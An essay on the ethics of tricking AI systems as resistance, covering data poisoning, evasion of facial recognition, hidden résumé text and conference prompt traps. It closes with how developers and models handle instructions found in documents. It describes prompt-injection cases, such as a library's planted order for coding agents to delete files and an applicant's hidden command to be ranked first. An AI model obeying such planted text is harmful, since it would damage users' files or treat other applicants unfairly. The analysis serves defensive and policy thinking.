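In 2019, DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced a programme to make machine learning "safe and incapable of being deceived". Albert and colleagues object that it never specified safe from whom, or deceived by whom. They describe several good uses for attack techniques. Someone might find out whether a company's facial recognition database contains their picture, which could decide whether they can sue. A photographer might publish pictures of a demonstration without letting software identify the protesters. Researchers might test whether a lender's secret model relies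 on race or gender. A defence that stops criminals from using these techniques would also stop these people.

The same paper describes a hypothetical government that uses facial recognition against peaceful protesters. They cover their faces, so the government gets software that can recognise partly covered faces. They try specially designed clothing and then glasses, and the government improves its software again. Eventually it identifies people by their irises or the way they walk instead. Each change looks like an ordinary security improvement, but the protesters end up under more intrusive surveillance than before. The example counts against the protesters' tactics as well as the engineers', because both sides keep escalating.

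The argument is strongest when people cannot refuse a system and its operators mistreat them. It does not justify leaving a hospital's software open to poisoning. Whether a system should be made harder to trick depends on what it does, and Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) write in *Adversarial for Good?* that researchers seldom consider this. They wanted to know why people who study attacks on AI so rarely see the AI model as the adversary.

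A review of 91 papers on attacks and defences from the 2020 NeurIPS conference found that 88 included a statement about the work's effects on society. The researchers who wrote these statements treated resistance to attack as good in itself in 62 of them, did not in 11, and were unclear in 15. They mentioned harms to society other than security problems in only 13. They assumed that attackers are bad and defenders good in 38, rejected that assumption in 8, and took no clear position in 42.

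The paper's summary says most of these researchers made both assumptions, but its figures show this only for the first. The 38 are a minority of the 88, though a large majority of those who took a side. The conference had only just begun to require the statements, and 58 of them mostly repeated their own papers' conclusions, so some may have been written more in haste than from conviction. The statements are still decent evidence that people who design defences don't often ask whom those defences will be used against.

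Asking would not always help an engineer, because a technique that protects a hospital will also protect a secret police force. One of the research teams quoted in the 2021 paper remarked that no method of making models robust "can be applied only to positive-impact applications". Developers have more control over whom they sell to and what help they give afterwards. In their 2020 paper, Albert and colleagues recommend that companies check their customers' human rights records, turn some customers away, and refuse to strengthen a system against people such as protesters. They also want products to keep a log of attacks. That seems risky, because a repressive government would want a list of people who tried to evade its cameras. Albert and colleagues admit that voluntary measures of this kind have had limited success in stopping the misuse of spyware.

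Defences can also harm the people a system judges. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a system built mainly to withstand attack may become less accurate and less fair. An employer that protects its résumé software against hidden text should therefore check that the software treats honest applicants at least as well as before.

### Resistance as correction from outside

In 2020, Bogdan Kulynych and his colleagues proposed "protective optimization technologies", which Vincent and colleagues describe as tools that let people contest or subvert a system that harms them. On this view, someone who tricks a system may be correcting a mistake that its designers cannot see or have no reason to fix.

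Suppose a navigation app shortens drivers' journeys by sending thousands of cars down a quiet street. Its designers measured the time drivers saved but not the effect on residents' sleep. The residents report roadworks that don't exist, and the cars go elsewhere. These false reports are an attack on the map, and they mislead drivers who did nothing wrong. They also reveal a harm that the designers overlooked. If the company just deletes the reports, the map will be accurate again, but the traffic will return and keep the residents awake.

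The 43 open disputes that Pi and colleagues studied suggest that complaining often achieves little, which weakens any reply from the company that the residents should have complained. When Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, the airline told the customer that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". The state of Idaho claimed that the formula it used to set Medicaid budgets was a trade secret. The people affected won a court-ordered replacement in 2017, but fourteen years into the dispute, the state has still not fully introduced it.

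Some organisations did respond quickly. Stanford University's algorithm for distributing Covid vaccines and the British exam algorithm caused disputes that ended within a year. In these cases the harm was obvious, everyone knew who was responsible, and a cheap alternative was available. Pi and colleagues relied on public sources, so they would have missed complaints that a company settled quietly. Even so, an organisation that has dismissed open complaints has weak grounds to object that resisters should have complained openly.

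A more serious objection is that resistance is poor evidence of what people want. A developer who finds ten thousand altered pictures can't tell whether their owners want payment, want to be left out, or dislike one product. One enthusiast may have altered them all. Hidden text in résumés is just as ambiguous, since some of it may come from templates. Developers can learn from resistance that something may be wrong, but they have to talk to the people affected to find out what.

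People who resist a system are also unlikely to be typical of the people it affects. A benefits claimant who is too ill to finish an online form cannot trick the software behind it either. A developer that treated resistance as a kind of vote would mostly serve people who are good with computers.

Developers may also worry that giving in to people who poison data will encourage others to do it. If artists who used Nightshade got licence fees while artists who wrote letters got nothing, the next group with a grievance would probably not write letters. A company can reduce this risk by offering the same remedy to everyone with the same complaint, whether or not they resisted, so that an individual artist gains nothing over her colleagues by poisoning her pictures. Other groups might still copy the campaign because it worked, so developers have a reason to deal with complaints before anyone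 poisons data.

### Securing the system and investigating the grievance

These objections are reasons for a developer not to take resistance at face value, but they don't justify ignoring the people behind it. A library that finds its fire door propped open has to shut it, but it should also find out whether people were using that door because they were in wheelchairs and couldn't manage the front steps.

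A developer can sometimes protect a model and respect an objection at the same time by discarding poisoned training data. If an artist wants developers not to use her pictures, a filter that removes them gives her what she asked for. Vincent and colleagues observe that poison a company detects and deletes amounts to a data strike, and they suggest that people could even use detectable poison for this purpose. For example, AdNauseam might make someone's record of ad clicks so useless that the search engine has to discard it.

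That is true only if the developer actually throws the altered pictures away. The system described in *LightShed* can detect altered pictures and remove the alterations. A developer could use such a system to clean an artist's pictures and then train on them, which would protect its users but override her refusal. This would be worse than training on her work without noticing the alterations, because the developer couldn't claim that it didn't know she objected.

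Even when the developer is honest about deletion, it removes only the altered copy. It leaves any older, unprotected pictures the developer already has and any models already trained on her work. Vincent and colleagues call it "data laundering" when a company deletes data but keeps a model trained on it. A developer that took her refusal seriously would at least leave out her other pictures when it next trained a model.

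Deleting poisoned data also requires finding it, which Vassilev and colleagues say "may be very difficult" in a large training set. Developers therefore have a practical reason to obey refusals when they collect material, since a page they never copied can't poison their training data.

Deletion suits the artist, who wants to be left out, but discarding a job applicant's résumé would punish her, because it amounts to rejecting her. A fair filter would remove the hidden lines and assess the rest. Deletion will not satisfy Poison Fountain's organisers, who want to damage models rather than withdraw from them, but a developer has no obligation to help them do that.

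### When the rule itself needs changing

People sometimes break a rule because it is a bad rule. The machine learning conference ICML had reason to suspect that its ban on using AI to review papers was such a rule. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) report that some senior researchers called total bans unrealistic, while others complained that reviewers who handed their work to AI were destroying authors' trust.

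The organisers asked 1,100 past reviewers to choose between two possible rules, and 150 replied. Several objected that neither option was a complete ban, so the organisers asked another 500 reviewers, this time with a ban as an option, and 74 replied. As reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred the ban, and about 30% strongly preferred a rule that allowed some AI. When they answered as authors, about half wanted a ban for their own papers.

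Around 70% of respondents said they were likely to use AI to polish their writing. About 40% would have found it harder to write reviews without AI and might have stopped reviewing. ICML therefore let reviewers under the looser of its two rules polish their text with AI, although this meant giving up some ways to detect violations. According to its policy, ICML also reserved the right to assign some reviewers to a rule at random so that it could compare the scores they gave.

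Only about one in seven of the people the organisers contacted replied, and the replies may not be typical. The organisers advised taking "a giant grain of salt" with the answers about whether people would obey. But they learned things from the surveys that they could not have learned by counting violations, including what reviewers used AI for and what authors thought about it.

ICML still enforced its rules, using the traps that flagged 795 reviews. But it is not an AI developer, and it had a strong reason to listen because it depends on volunteers. A company that receives far more applications than it needs has less reason to ask applicants what they think of its software, so a regulator or a court may have to make it ask.

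### What should an AI do with an instruction it finds?

Developers also have to decide in advance how a model should handle instructions from strangers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command", which ranks conflicting instructions by their source. It names OpenAI, the developers who build products on its models, and users as sources, but not the writer of a document that a user happens to open. An earlier edition of the rules put "Untrusted Text" last in its order of authority, according to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

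The writer's interests still matter. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its aims. A job applicant has no authority to give the employer's AI orders, but she is one of the others it might harm.

The simplest policy is for the model to ignore any instruction it finds in a document. Ignoring the instruction would have been right for both jqwik's order to delete files and Elliott's hidden request to the court. But developers can't guarantee that a model will do this, because language models receive documents and instructions together. Vassilev and colleagues advise people who build AI products to assume that some hidden instructions will succeed, and to limit in advance what the model can access.

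When a model ignores an instruction without mentioning it, the user doesn't find out that the instruction was there. Reporting it is usually better, as Claude Code did with jqwik, because the programmer can then decide whether to keep using the library. With résumés, the report should go to a person and should not automatically lower the applicant's score, since it may be a false alarm.

A model that points out a prompt trap warns the reviewer whom the conference set the trap to catch. The model can't reliably keep quiet about only those traps set by people with the authority to set them, because it often can't tell whether a conference or a dishonest author hid the text. A model that concealed things from its users whenever a document told it to would be far more dangerous than a few lazy reviewers. Conferences will probably have to accept that their traps will catch fewer people as models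 improve.

It is harder to decide whether an AI should respect the wish behind an instruction it refuses to follow. An agent should not have obeyed Johannes Link's order to delete files, but he also wanted AI agents to stop using his library. A coding agent could tell the programmer about that wish and ask whether to continue. It shouldn't simply stop using the library, because other people may have good reasons to go against a writer's wishes. A blind man may need an AI to read a web page aloud, and a note telling AI systems to keep out should not prevent him from using one. A landlord should not be able to stop a tenant from getting help with a contract by adding a line that forbids AI to read it.

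The balance is different when a developer collects pages for training, because the developer is taking them for its own use. If the writer has asked AI companies not to use a page, the developer can leave it out without depriving anyone of help they asked for.

An employer has no reason to grant an applicant's hidden command to rank her first, since doing so would harm the other applicants. But if she hid the command because she thought no person would ever read her application, the employer can address that concern by having somebody read it.

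### Opt-outs, appeals and penalties

The best way for developers to reduce resistance is to offer people a better alternative, such as a workable opt-out. When Albert and colleagues wrote in 2020, anyone who wanted to opt out of Clearview AI's facial recognition database had to send the company a photo of their government ID. People who don't trust a company with their photos are unlikely to send it their ID. An opt-out should require no more information than necessary, cover copies that other people have posted, and apply at least to every model the company trains afterwards.

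Digital Trends reported that OpenAI had begun to let artists remove their work from its training data by the time Nightshade's makers announced their tool. The article quotes the team calling Nightshade "a last defense for content creators against web scrapers" that disrespect their rights. If a developer offered an opt-out that worked, artists would no longer need a last defence against that developer. Anyone who kept poisoning pictures to hurt it would fail the test of necessity, and the developer would have a much better case for calling the act an attack. Developers who want the poisoning to stop therefore have a selfish reason to make opting out easy.

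People judged by an AI system need a way to appeal, and a successful appeal should help more than the person who made it. Pi and colleagues found that when an algorithm cut home care in Arkansas, officials made adjustments for individual plaintiffs but resisted changing the system. If Anna appeals and a recruiter finds that the software penalised her for being ill, the employer should look for other applicants with similar gaps. It should also tell the developer, which may be the only one able to correct the fault. Workday argued in court that it only supplied software and did not make hiring decisions. The court rejected that argument, but applicants should be able to find out who is responsible for a decision about them without going to court.

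A human reviewer can help only if they have the time to look properly and the authority to overrule the software. Otherwise, the reviewer may just take the blame. After a false facial recognition match led police in Detroit to accuse a woman who was eight months pregnant, the police chief blamed "poor investigative work". Pi and colleagues accept that such criticism is sometimes fair, but warn that it can protect the system and the people who chose it. An organisation that relies on human review should check how often its reviewers disagree with the software, and whether those disagreements have ever led it to change the software.

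Penalties should depend on what the person was trying to do and who would have been harmed, even though the filter treats everyone alike. A developer that finds a cloaked picture should delete it and leave the artist alone. An employer that finds true but hidden text in a résumé should ignore it and ask the applicant about it before deciding. The employer may reject the warehouse worker who invented a forklift certificate, because he would have put his colleagues in danger. Legal action may be appropriate against someone who plants false medical advice or tries to have strangers' files deleted. In each case, the person should have a chance to explain first, because the evidence may be misleading.

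Developers could also reward people who report faults openly. Vassilev and colleagues list bug bounties, payments to outsiders who find security flaws, among the ways to test a model. A company could offer similar payments for evidence of unfair decisions. If Anna could show that the software marks down people who have been ill, she would have found a fault at least as serious as one that lets an applicant cheat.
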